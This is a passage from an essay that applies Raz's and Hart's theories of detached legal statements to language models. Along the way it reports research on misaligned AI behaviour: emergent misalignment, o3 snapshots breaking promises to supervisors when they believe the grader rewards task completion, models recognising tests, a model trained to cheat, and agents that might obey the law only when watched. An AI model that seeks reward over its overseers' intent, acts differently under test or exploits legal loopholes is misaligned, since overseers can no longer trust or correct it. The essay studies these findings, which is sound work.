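A language model can make an error that does not arise in Raz's examples, which is to state a real norm correctly but from a point of view that is not the user's. For example, a Shafi'i user might ask whether he must pray with the congregation, and the model might give him the Hanbali answer without saying that it is Hanbali. He could check the answer against a respectable book and still not discover the mistake.

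*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings of the four main Sunni schools, taken from an encyclopedia published in Kuwait, and on whether they could recognise when not to answer. GPT-4o was the most accurate, and all the models did worse in Arabic than in English. The test covers the schools' established positions but leaves out fatwas, which are more specific and take account of the circumstances. The friend with the keys wants something more like a fatwa. A high score would show that a model can do the part of the adviser's work that resembles looking things up.

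Knowing when not to answer matters because a model can invent an answer where the clerk with the printed sheet would see that the case isn't on it. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which draws on 38 legal texts spanning more than 1,200 years, found a troubling pattern of confident fabrication, and giving models worked examples did not solve their problems. It also found large differences between proprietary models and those that anyone can download. A newer test, *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), covers seven fields of Islamic scholarship at three levels of difficulty. It includes open-ended questions about passages from classical works, which models can't answer by picking from a list.

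### When the taxi driver refuses the fare

At the end of a ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out. An Iranian would recognise the offer as part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying. Persian speakers learn when to do this from years of living among others who do it, not from any statute or code.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 short scenes from Iranian life, which native speakers reviewed. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenes. For example, an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and offers a cup should decline at first. Taarof would be out of place in the rest, as when an employee has brought a traditional drink to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, where declining might seem disrespectful. The model plays one of the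 people in the scene, and a second model, GPT-4, checks its reply against the expected behaviour. Three groups of eleven people answered a sample of the same scenes.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

On this evidence, the models were about as good as human outsiders who had not studied the practice. The scores in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, because someone who had never heard of taarof and took every offer at face value would do well there. General good manners didn't help much. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies were right where taarof was expected.

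The tests differ in too many ways for their scores to show whether models do worse as norms become less source-based. Models did score low where there was no code to consult, and they tracked human judgement closely when given both a rule's wording and its purpose. But one result from the taarof test points to another explanation for the low scores. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. Translation adds no information about what Iranians expect, so the models must already have absorbed much of the norm from ordinary Persian writing, and the English prompts failed to bring it out. On Islamic rulings, however, models did worse in Arabic, although it is the language of the classical sources.

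The models in the taarof test had to act on the norm, in character and without anyone mentioning it, which the Catholic adviser never had to do. A model that accepts the free ride might still answer correctly if a tourist asked what to say to the driver, just as someone who knows that guests should refuse the first offer of tea can forget to refuse it. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even then, further training on a few hundred examples substantially improved Llama 3's replies, which suggests that a model can learn an unwritten norm from cases, much as Nadia did.

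### Whose "should" is it?

A competent answer can still mislead if the person who asked takes it for the speaker's own view. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, deals with detached speech without using the term. It sets a high standard of honesty and rules out even white lies, but it allows that Claude is not deceiving anyone if it "answers questions accurately within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". In its example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can always ask Claude directly what it thinks about that.

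Anthropic treats role-play and persuasive essays separately, as "performative" assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views. Claude may say false things in a role, but its answers within a framework have to be accurate. A model that gives the wrong meaning for a tarot card has made a mistake, just as the Catholic would have if he had told his friend to take the keys. On this point the constitution agrees with Raz and fits less well with theories that treat a detached speaker as only pretending.

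Raz's cases also depend on context, but mostly on what the listener knows about the speaker. Most people who ask a language model a question know nothing comparable about it. The tarot question names the framework, but that only tells the user which standard the answer applies, not whether the model accepts it. A professional tarot reader who believed in tarot might give the same explanation.

Published rules could supply some of the missing knowledge. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, and says that AI needs a clear public framework of this kind. But few people will read such a document before asking a model whether they may eat prawns. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, as long as it doesn't claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. If a parish website offered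 Claude's advice under the name "Brother Martin", a visitor would have good reason to take the advice as committed.

The constitution forbids Claude from creating false impressions, including through "misleading implicature". If Mullins is right that "ought" normally suggests endorsement, every unqualified "you ought" from a model risks breaking that rule unless the context removes the suggestion. The permission to answer within a framework and the ban on misleading implicature therefore both depend on what the particular user will take the answer to mean.

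Suppose a woman's religious community tells her to shun her brother, who has left it. She has begun to doubt the community, and she asks a language model, "Do I have to stop speaking to him?" The community's rules require it. If the model answers "Yes, you must" and she understands this as a statement of those rules, she learns only what the elders had already told her. If she takes it as the model's own judgement, she will think that a well-informed party with no stake in the quarrel has looked at her situation and agreed with the elders. She may then give up her brother because she mistook a restatement of the elders' view for independent support for it.

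Similar mistakes can do physical harm. Anthropic says Claude should be careful with questions about alternative medicine, mainly because of its harm-avoidance principles rather than its honesty principles. That is right if the user knows the answer only reports what herbalists recommend. But if a man who has found a lump asks which herb he should take for it and reads the reply as a recommendation, he has also been misled, whether or not it harms him.

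A user can also stop asking within the framework partway through a conversation. She might spend an hour asking what canon law says about annulment, and then write, "So should I go back to him?" A friend would probably realise that she was no longer asking about canon law. A model that carries on in the same way will tell her what canon law says when she wants advice about her life.

The obvious remedy is to name the standard, as in "By your community's rules, yes." This adds a few words and makes it easier for the woman with the brother to ask what else there is to consider. She needs the qualifier because she may be asking whether the rule should decide the matter. But a qualifier that nobody needs can sound like disapproval, as Landay noticed about "legally". An observant Jew who asks about his keys for the third Sabbath in a row doesn't want to be reminded each time that the rule is his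 and not the model's.

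## The language model speaking as Aristotle: saying and believing

If a model reminds a user that a rule is his and not the model's, this suggests that a model could have rules of its own. Raz's examples rest on the same assumption about people. When the Catholic says "You should leave your keys at home", we call his answer detached because he has a religion of his own, which is not his friend's. If he had no views about anything, it would be hard to say what he was detached from. We need to know whether a model has anything that functions like the Catholic's own views to decide whether its "you ought" is committed, detached or neither.

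A language model will normally state that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if someone asks it to speak as Aristotle, it will state that the Sun orbits the Earth. The Catholic isn't playing a role in this way, since he gives accurate advice and never pretends to be Orthodox. But when the claim is factual, as Aristotle's is, researchers can examine the model's internal workings to see whether they still represent the claim as false during the role-play.

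### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran this test with 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, the researchers had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Comparing the two sets shows whether playing Darwin changes how the model treats Darwin's errors in particular or falsehoods in general.

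To find out what the model represented as true, they used truth probes. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A truth probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights using 800 true and 800 false statements of plain fact, so that true statements would get high scores and false ones low scores. They then put each score *s* on a common scale:

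*z* = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Here *F* is the average score of false statements and *T* the average score of true ones, so a typical falsehood gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. If playing Darwin led the model to represent the aether as real, the aether statement's score should rise towards 1.

Two further tests measured behaviour. In the first, the researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the first model stood by the claim. In the other test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, a model that had just said the aether carries light might be asked whether light could cross completely empty space.

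A prompt saying who the character was, when it lived and what it could not know was enough to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer every question about its identity as the character would. But the model's representation of truth hardly changed. Playing a role lowered the probe's scores for nearly all claims, including true ones, and lowered them least for false claims the character would believe. The role therefore had some effect, but the model was still far from representing those false claims as true.

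### Training a character and training a villain

Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of further training. The lightest used 300 answers that Claude had written in character. The trained model almost always gave the character's name, era and occupation, and its style was much more convincing than with a prompt alone. When challenged about the character's errors, however, it usually backed down, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving way to every objection.

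Character training goes further. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a version with three stages. First, a person writes a constitution, a short description of the character's voice and outlook. Another model then answers questions as the constitution requires, and the model in training is trained to favor those answers over its usual ones. Finally, it is trained on descriptions of itself that a model has written in character. When Sturgeon and colleagues did this with their 15 characters, Llama defended most of the characters' errors. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which suggests that it had taken on the characters' beliefs and also come to reject some of what they would have rejected.

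In emergent misalignment, researchers train a model to do one narrow kind of harm, such as giving bad medical advice, and it starts to express malicious views about unrelated subjects, though nobody has asked it to play a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by supposing that training on an answer makes the model's assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. Someone who gives patients dangerous advice is more likely than most people to be malicious in general. The Llama version that Sturgeon and colleagues trained this way gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, yet this training shifted the probe's scores more than the other two kinds of training did.

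| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift for false claims | False claims defended | False claims reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only partly comparable. The first two concern the characters' errors. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% covers 13 kinds of false claim, including simple factual mistakes whose scores barely changed. The probe readings for character training and emergent misalignment also come from different layers of the model. At the layer the researchers used for emergent misalignment, the figure for character training is +0.201, much closer to +0.28. Even +0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance from a typical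 falsehood to a typical truth.

The contrast between light role-play and emergent misalignment holds despite these qualifications. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a model on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples the misaligned model was trained on. It defended her errors 3.3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its own false claims 45.8% of the time. The amount of training therefore doesn't explain the difference.

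Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's view of the world. Marks and colleagues instead treat emergent misalignment as another case of selecting a character. One way to reconcile the two views is to say that the ordinary assistant stays the same when it plays Darwin, but that training on bad medical advice changes the assistant itself. If that is right, the assistant is the best candidate for a speaker with views of its own.

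The experiment suggests that a model can speak as an outsider, saying what Darwin would have said while its representation of the facts barely changes. Its fluent assertions are therefore poor evidence that it has come to share his outlook. Some training does change that representation, however. A parish that only prompts a model to be "Brother Martin" probably gets a model that plays the part without believing what it says. Character training might bring the same model closer to belief, at least about matters of fact.

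### From facts to values

None of the characters' errors resembles the Catholic's advice, "You should leave your keys at home." The instructions for writing them required objectively false claims and ruled out "subjective or unfalsifiable beliefs", giving religious claims as an example. A truth probe might not help with the advice anyway. If "should" is relative to rabbinical law, the sentence is true whoever says it, so a high score would not show whether the speaker endorses that law.

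The tests of emergent misalignment included some moral claims, such as that torturing animals for entertainment is acceptable. On Llama, the scores for such claims rose by only 0.05. But the probe was trained on plain facts, so it is unclear what a small change in its score indicates about moral conviction.

Even with facts, a probe may be tracking something other than belief, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and use "belief" as shorthand for what the probe and the behavioural tests measure. They checked that the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. The pattern of numbers that separates a character's errors from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the pattern that separates truths from falsehoods. The probe's scores also predicted behaviour to some extent. After the lightest training, models defended about 7% of statements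 with fairly low scores and 27% of those with fairly high ones. These results show that the scores are informative, but they don't establish that the scores measure belief.

Research on moral role-play has so far relied more on questionnaires. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used a standard one with 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked 15 models to answer each question ten times as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5, and calculated two quantities:

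- *Robustness* is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings a model gives to one question as one character, averaged over all questions and characters.
- *Susceptibility* is the standard deviation of a model's average ratings across characters, calculated for each question and then averaged over the questions.

Robustness varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, meaning its repeated ratings typically differed by about a hundredth of a point. Grok 4 scored 3.3, meaning its ratings typically differed by about a third of a point. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04, and the same two models were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.77.

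The "robustness" score measures how consistently a model plays each character, not how firm its moral convictions are. Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers from one character to the next about as much as Grok 4 did, but its answers varied less when it played the same character repeatedly. Costa and colleagues suspect that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant produces this consistency, because models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size.

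The models also answered the questionnaire without a character. Their average rating for questions about purity was then 1.95, compared with 4.40 when they played one of the characters and 1.02 when they played another. The ratings without a character could be the models' own moral views, but they could equally be the answers of one more character, the assistant. A questionnaire can't show which, and nobody challenged the models afterwards to see which ratings they would stand by.

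Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, distinguishes three things a model speaking for a group might do. It might reproduce the group's characteristic words and stories, match the group's average survey answers, or reconstruct how members reason, including the trade-offs they make, where they disagree with each other and how they respond when their interests conflict. Neuman thinks only the third is a serious simulation of the group's moral reasoning, and proposes testing for it by giving people and models the same dilemmas. Characters with mixed loyalties, such as a religious progressive, would be especially informative because a model can't construct them from a single stereotype.

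On Neuman's scale, the questionnaire could show at most that a model matches a group's average answers, and even for that we would need answers from real people like the characters. Even a model that reasoned exactly as devout Catholics do might not share their values, since Nadia could reason about snitching much as the pupils did and still think their code was bad. Neuman says that a model represents many social identities "without personally inhabiting any one of them". Nadia doesn't inhabit the pupils' outlook either, but she has an outlook of her own.

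### Whether anyone stands behind the roles

Some researchers would say it is a mistake to look for the model's own view. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, even when it is a helpful assistant. They conclude that its behaviour is "role play all the way down". One of their examples is a chatbot prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. We can say that the salesman is lying, but on this view the intention to deceive belongs to that character, not to the model that produces his words.

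If they are right, a model doesn't express its own view when it speaks as Aristotle or when it says as the assistant that the Earth orbits the Sun. Its speech would be neither committed nor detached, because the model would have no views to be detached from.

The contrast would still hold within the story, though. An atheist can write a novel in which a Catholic advises an Orthodox Jewish friend on rabbinical law, and the advice is detached because the Catholic doesn't accept that law, whatever the novelist believes. The assistant might likewise be a character who explains rabbinical law without accepting it. Its answers would then be detached from the assistant's own views, not the model's.

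In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. We can usefully attribute these states to a system to explain and predict what it does, whether or not they amount to real beliefs and desires. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Chalmers holds that a system that never drops a character *realises* it instead of merely playing it. If an actor went on being Hamlet on and off stage for forty years, saying that he was only pretending would no longer be useful.

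*Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes a related reply, that after training the assistant is a privileged and stable role, no longer one fleeting role among many. This seems the best answer to the view that a model is nothing but its roles. It requires only that the assistant persist, which researchers can test, and not that there be a hidden believer behind it.

There is some evidence that a model's usual dispositions show through the roles it plays. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts, and compared each of 3,846 decisions with what the same model did without the role. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default choice was one the character would accept. Where the two diverged, the model was more cautious, holding back where the character would have pressed on.

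In a stranger example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a probability problem if a coin lands heads and asks for a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the *user's* voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before its training as an assistant had no such preference. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model is neutrally simulating a character or is an agent using the character as a mask.

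Berger and Dung propose a more direct test: checking whether a model's belief-like and desire-like states change with the character it is playing. If all of them change, the model probably only simulates characters who have beliefs, but if some stay the same, not everything about the model is role-play. The results of Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that some do stay the same, since the representation of truth barely changed under a prompt or light training. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that claims a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same, and the claims whose representations changed were relevant to the conversation. Testing a model with a short prompt to be Darwin may therefore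 understate how much its representations would change over an hour of conversation in that role.

For values, the evidence favours role-play more strongly. Berger and Dung describe a 2026 experiment with a probe that seems to track how much a model likes a task. While the assistant was active, the probe gave high readings for mathematics and low ones for writing a phishing email. When the model switched to an evil character, the probe gave high readings for phishing. Endorsing a rule is probably more like preferring a task than like representing a fact. So a model might still represent the truth about the aether while playing Darwin, but have no values beyond those of the character speaking.

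How much this matters depends on which account of commitment we use. Acceptance in Hart's sense is only a standing disposition, which a sufficiently persistent assistant could have. It could criticise dishonesty across many conversations and explain the rules of omertà without ever applying them to anyone. Raz expects a committed speaker to endorse the rule morally, and a steady pattern of behaviour might not be enough for that. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to a single thread of conversation, so even a standing disposition would last only as long as that thread. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan allows that a longer life and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a character and being one.

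The assistant is also less stable in some conversations than in others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) locates the assistant in the model's internal representations. Asked to act as a judge who follows precedent, Google's Gemma 2 introduced itself as "Judge LawBot" and explained that it was an AI. When the researchers shifted those representations away from the assistant, Gemma declared, "I am the gavel". Models can also drift away from the assistant without this intervention. They tend to remain the assistant while helping with code or editing, but to drift when the conversation becomes philosophical or emotional, as it is likely to when a woman asks whether she must stop speaking to her brother.

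## The judge and the AI agent who apply law without believing in it

When a woman asks a language model whether she must stop speaking to her brother, the model gives advice and leaves the decision to her. A judge who orders a tenant out of her flat makes a decision that the tenant must obey. AI systems have begun to make decisions too.

Suppose a statute lets landlords evict anyone whose rent is more than a week late. Judge Varga thinks the statute is cruel, but he has a mortgage and two children at university, so he stays on the bench and applies it. When Dina loses her job and pays nine days late, he tells her, "You must leave by Friday." He keeps his opinion of the statute to himself.

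### Why Raz thought the judge must pretend

Raz distinguished strong from weak acceptance. A judge who strongly accepts the eviction statute fully endorses it and believes that tenants like Dina morally ought to leave. Varga accepts it only weakly, because he applies it for reasons of his own and doesn't believe that she ought to leave.

For Raz, self-interest can't justify a demand on someone else. Varga's mortgage explains why he says "You must leave", but it gives Dina no reason to leave. When he says it as a judge, he speaks as if she had a moral duty to go, though he doesn't believe she has one. According to Carpentier, Raz therefore treated weak acceptance as insincere commitment. On this view, Varga has to pretend to endorse the law every time he applies it.

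Dina's solicitor, who also thinks the statute is cruel, had told her the same thing in the same words that morning. But the solicitor wasn't pretending to endorse the statute, because she was giving detached advice and Dina knew it. Varga does present himself as endorsing it, and as Carpentier points out, an insincere committed statement is not a detached one. Dina would have no complaint if she later learned what her solicitor thinks, but if she learned what Varga thinks, she might well ask how he could put her out of her home.

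Varga could avoid the pretence by saying, "I think this law is cruel, but I have to apply it." Raz could interpret this in two ways. Varga may believe that judges morally ought to apply even laws they dislike, in which case he is committed to the legal system though not to this statute. Or he may only be stating what the law requires, as the solicitor did, and signing the order because he needs the job. In that case he is honest, but the bailiffs will still come on Friday, and his honesty does not justify the eviction.

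### Hart's settled practice

In *Essays on Bentham*, Hart accepted the distinction between weak and strong acceptance but denied that weak acceptance is insincere. As Carpentier reports the argument, judges decide cases as members of an institution, not as independent moral agents. The institution has a "settled practice of adjudication" that requires every judge to apply the laws that certain criteria pick out. This practice gives Varga a reason to apply the statute whatever its merits. Every other judge has the same reason, so it isn't a private one like his mortgage.

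An examiner who marks history papers for a fee is in a similar position. Suppose she thinks it is silly that the marking scheme gives two marks for the date of a battle and only one for explaining why it was fought. If someone asks her why a candidate got two marks, she will still cite the scheme and not her fee, and she expects the other examiners to do the same. Her fee explains only why she does the work. Hart can likewise say that Varga's salary explains why he does his job, but not why he rules as he does.

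This makes Hart's weak acceptance more demanding than Raz's. Varga must suppose that other judges share his reason, because without their acceptance he would have no practice to follow. A judge who thought all his colleagues decided cases by tossing coins could still apply statutes for the money, but he couldn't appeal to a settled practice.

Carpentier mentions an objection by the legal philosopher Michael Green, that Hart doesn't tell us why officials should justify their decisions by this practice instead of by prudence or morality. If we ask the examiner why she follows a silly scheme, she might give a moral reason, that it would be unfair to candidates if every examiner used a different one, or a prudential reason, that the board would stop hiring her. One of Hart's examples is a judge who applies the law because she swore when she took office to continue the established practice. She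 needs no view about the law's merits, but keeping an oath looks like a moral reason for applying it.

Swaminathan (2017) suggests that the difficulty is more fundamental, tracing the paradox Hart confessed to in *Essays on Bentham* to two incompatible ideas about the source of law's normativity. One idea is that it comes from an objective moral requirement that gives people reasons, and the other is that it comes from an attitude that motivates them. A settled practice is neither a moral requirement nor an attitude, so Hart still had to explain how such a practice gives a judge a reason.

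Hart's reply seems to answer the charge of pretence. When Varga says "You must leave", he can sincerely mean that judges in his system have to decide this way. But Raz also asked what reason *Dina* has to leave, and a practice among judges doesn't obviously give her one.

### Holton's hint

Although Richard Holton thinks that accepting the law involves believing there are moral reasons for it, in 1998 he proposed a way to keep that belief out of the meaning of legal statements. He agreed with Raz that "ought" has the same meaning in law and morals. But he argued that if "Legally, Dina ought to leave" meant that she morally ought to, it would be false whenever she had no moral duty to leave. No positivist can accept this, because it implies that a law stops creating legal duties whenever it is unjust.

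According to Carpentier, Holton held that the legal statement only *implicates* the moral one, much as Mullins thinks "ought" implicates endorsement. Varga can therefore add "though morally you have every right to stay" without contradicting himself. If he says nothing more, he may mislead Dina about her moral duties, but he hasn't said anything false about them.

This makes the charge against Varga less serious, and it may be weaker still in a real courtroom, because most people know that judges apply laws they didn't write. If Dina assumes that Varga is just doing his job, she won't take "You must leave" as a moral judgement, and his silence won't mislead her. The charge of pretence fits better if he also lectures her about the duty to pay rent on time.

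Varga's beliefs probably matter less to Dina than how reliably he applies the law, including the parts that protect her. A judge who applies it for the salary may give the same rulings as one who endorses it, but his rulings may change if a landlord offers him more than his salary.

### An AI agent as a subject of law

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending messages or spending money, often with little supervision. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges because both extrapolate from past examples to new situations and have to choose when more than one answer fits. But an agent is also like the people who appear before judges, since its own actions can comply with the law or break it.

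In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes sales forecasts for investors. Between them they might breach the websites' terms of service, infringe a patent and commit fraud. The law doesn't recognise the agents as persons, but Kolt calls them *de facto* subjects of law because their conduct can be lawful or unlawful.

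One way to control such agents is to threaten them with sanctions, as Austin and Holmes would suggest. The authorities could confiscate an agent's assets, ban it from certain activities, modify it or destroy it. Kolt sees three difficulties:

1. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them money.
2. People may be unable to disable an agent whose abilities exceed theirs.
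3. Threats may not deter agents, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies.

Kolt therefore considers designing agents that take Hart's internal point of view. Kolt expects that such agents would be disposed to obey the law even where nobody could punish them, and that they might respect its spirit as well as its letter. Kolt illustrates the second benefit with a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new ways around the rules, including some that humans could not understand.

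The first benefit follows almost directly from Hart's definition, because a person who accepts a rule doesn't need a threat to follow it. The second benefit, that the agent won't exploit loopholes, requires more than accepting the law as a standard. The agent would also have to understand what each law is for and give weight to that purpose. Hart's churchgoer may not know why men should bare their heads but still insist that they do, and a tax adviser who would never break the law may spend her career looking for loopholes in it.

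Kolt's proposal also requires more of agents than Hart's theory requires of citizens. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if only its officials took the internal point of view. A higher standard for agents may be justified, since they are harder to punish and could number in the billions.

Kolt doubts that anyone can yet build such an agent. Making agents follow instructions reliably is already hard, and getting them to see themselves as bound by duty is "a tall order". A very capable agent might also behave lawfully when it recognises a test and break the law where people can't detect it. Kolt suggests that governments could require the documents that guide models' behaviour to say more about obeying the law. Claude's Constitution, for example, doesn't include legal compliance among its "hard constraints".

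### Three designs

Suppose a landlord has an AI agent manage the accounts for forty flats and tells it to keep costs down. The law requires landlords to return a deposit within ten days of the tenant moving out. One former tenant, who is owed £1,200, has moved to New Zealand and will never sue. The fine for keeping a deposit is £3,000, but the council catches only about 2% of offenders, so the expected fine is £60.

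| Design | What it tells the landlord | What it does with the deposit | What would change its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts sanctions | "You probably won't be fined" | Keeps it | Stricter enforcement |
| States the law but isn't moved by it | "You must return it by Friday" | Follows the landlord's instructions | Different instructions |
| Treats the law as a standard | "You must return it by Friday" | Returns it | A change in the law |

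An agent that only predicts sanctions behaves like Holmes's bad man. It would return deposits if the council began checking every account, and go back to keeping them once the checks stopped.

An agent that states the law without being motivated by it is like a detached adviser, and that may be enough for giving advice. It becomes risky when the agent can also make payments. If the landlord adds "and obey the law", the agent will return the deposit, but only because the landlord said so. Kolt reports that explicit instructions to comply sometimes make agents more law-abiding, but they won't help if the person giving the instructions is dishonest.

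An agent that treats the law as a standard will return the money even if the landlord would prefer to keep it, and it need not think the law is good. Varga belongs in the same row of the table when he acts as a judge, although he thinks the eviction statute is cruel. Hart's concept of acceptance suits engineers better than Raz's concept of endorsement because acceptance requires only a standing disposition, which they can test for without deciding whether the agent has moral convictions.

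The drawback is that an agent of this kind might also enforce the eviction statute against Dina and every other tenant who pays late. Kolt describes the internal point of view as a commitment to comply with a law whatever its content. Elsewhere, Kolt warns that agents able to detect and punish every minor offence could stifle civil disobedience and make unjust laws harder to resist. Hart's acceptance is less rigid than Kolt's description suggests, because a person can accept a law as a standard and still think something else matters more in a particular case. Designers would therefore have to decide which other standards an agent should have, because the internal point of view doesn't specify those standards.

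### Whether training produces a bad man

If the council checked every account, the agent that predicts sanctions and the agent that treats the law as a standard would both return every deposit. An experiment on a similar problem in AI training suggests a way to tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour will look the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

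Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader to test whether they were seeking reward. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The researchers trained the claims into the models because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code as the user wanted.

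The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The copy with the 9% rate had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. It usually kept its promises anyway, apparently because it thought the grader would reward it for doing so.

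The same thing happened with trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so training hadn't just made them more responsive to everyone's wishes. The effect was also much stronger in a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

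The late snapshot of o3 has something in common with the bad man, who keeps his promises when he expects to suffer for breaking them. But the bad man avoids punishment to protect other things he wants, whereas a model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, and their test doesn't distinguish between them. The difference would matter once supervision ended, because a model that sought approval only as a means would have no further reason to behave as the grader wanted.

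The experiment didn't test obedience to law, and deployed models normally have safety training. Its results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more like the bad man, but not that every agent trained this way will become like him.

Rewarding lawful behaviour is therefore an unreliable way to produce Kolt's law-abiding agent. An agent that obeys the law only because it expects a reward will score as well in training as one that treats the law as a standard, so training cannot favour the second. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning.

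However, their method might provide the measurement that Kolt thought would be hard to devise. Researchers could teach one copy of the landlord's agent that the council checks every deposit, and another that the council has closed its enforcement office. If the second copy keeps more deposits, the agent is responding to sanctions. They could then keep enforcement the same and teach the copies different deadlines for returning the money. An agent that treats the law as a standard should follow whichever deadline it believes is the law.

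### Machines as judges

Even an agent that passed both tests might not be fit to replace Judge Varga. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue against letting language models decide what laws mean. They are responding mainly to American judges who interpret statutes by the ordinary meaning of their words. Some of these judges hope a model can identify this meaning more objectively than a judge can.

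In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber's longer sentence depended on whether pointing a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Judge Kevin Newsom repeatedly asked three AI models what the phrase ordinarily means. In their answers, it consistently required tangible force, which matched the dictionary and his own intuition.

Pruss and Allen object that such a method only moves the judge's subjective choices elsewhere. Someone has to decide how to word the question and how much context to include, and the model's developers have already made choices that the judge can't see. Pruss and Allen also deny that ordinary meaning is a fact that can be discovered. Judges who rely on it say they want to know how a *reasonable* reader would understand a law, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgement. Two other scholars had tried different prompts on ChatGPT until its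 answers about which objects are "vehicles" resembled people's answers in a survey. Pruss and Allen reply that this just reproduces the survey.

Their other main argument would apply even to a model that predicted exactly how the public would decide a case. A judge who adopted its answer would still be failing in her duty to decide the case herself, just as she would if she flipped a coin or polled a hundred citizens. The objection is that the constitution gives the decision to the judge. It doesn't depend on the model lacking the internal point of view, since it would apply to the poll even if all hundred citizens accepted the law wholeheartedly. The argument is strong against a judge who quietly hands over her work, but weaker against a country that openly changes its constitution to let machines decide some cases.

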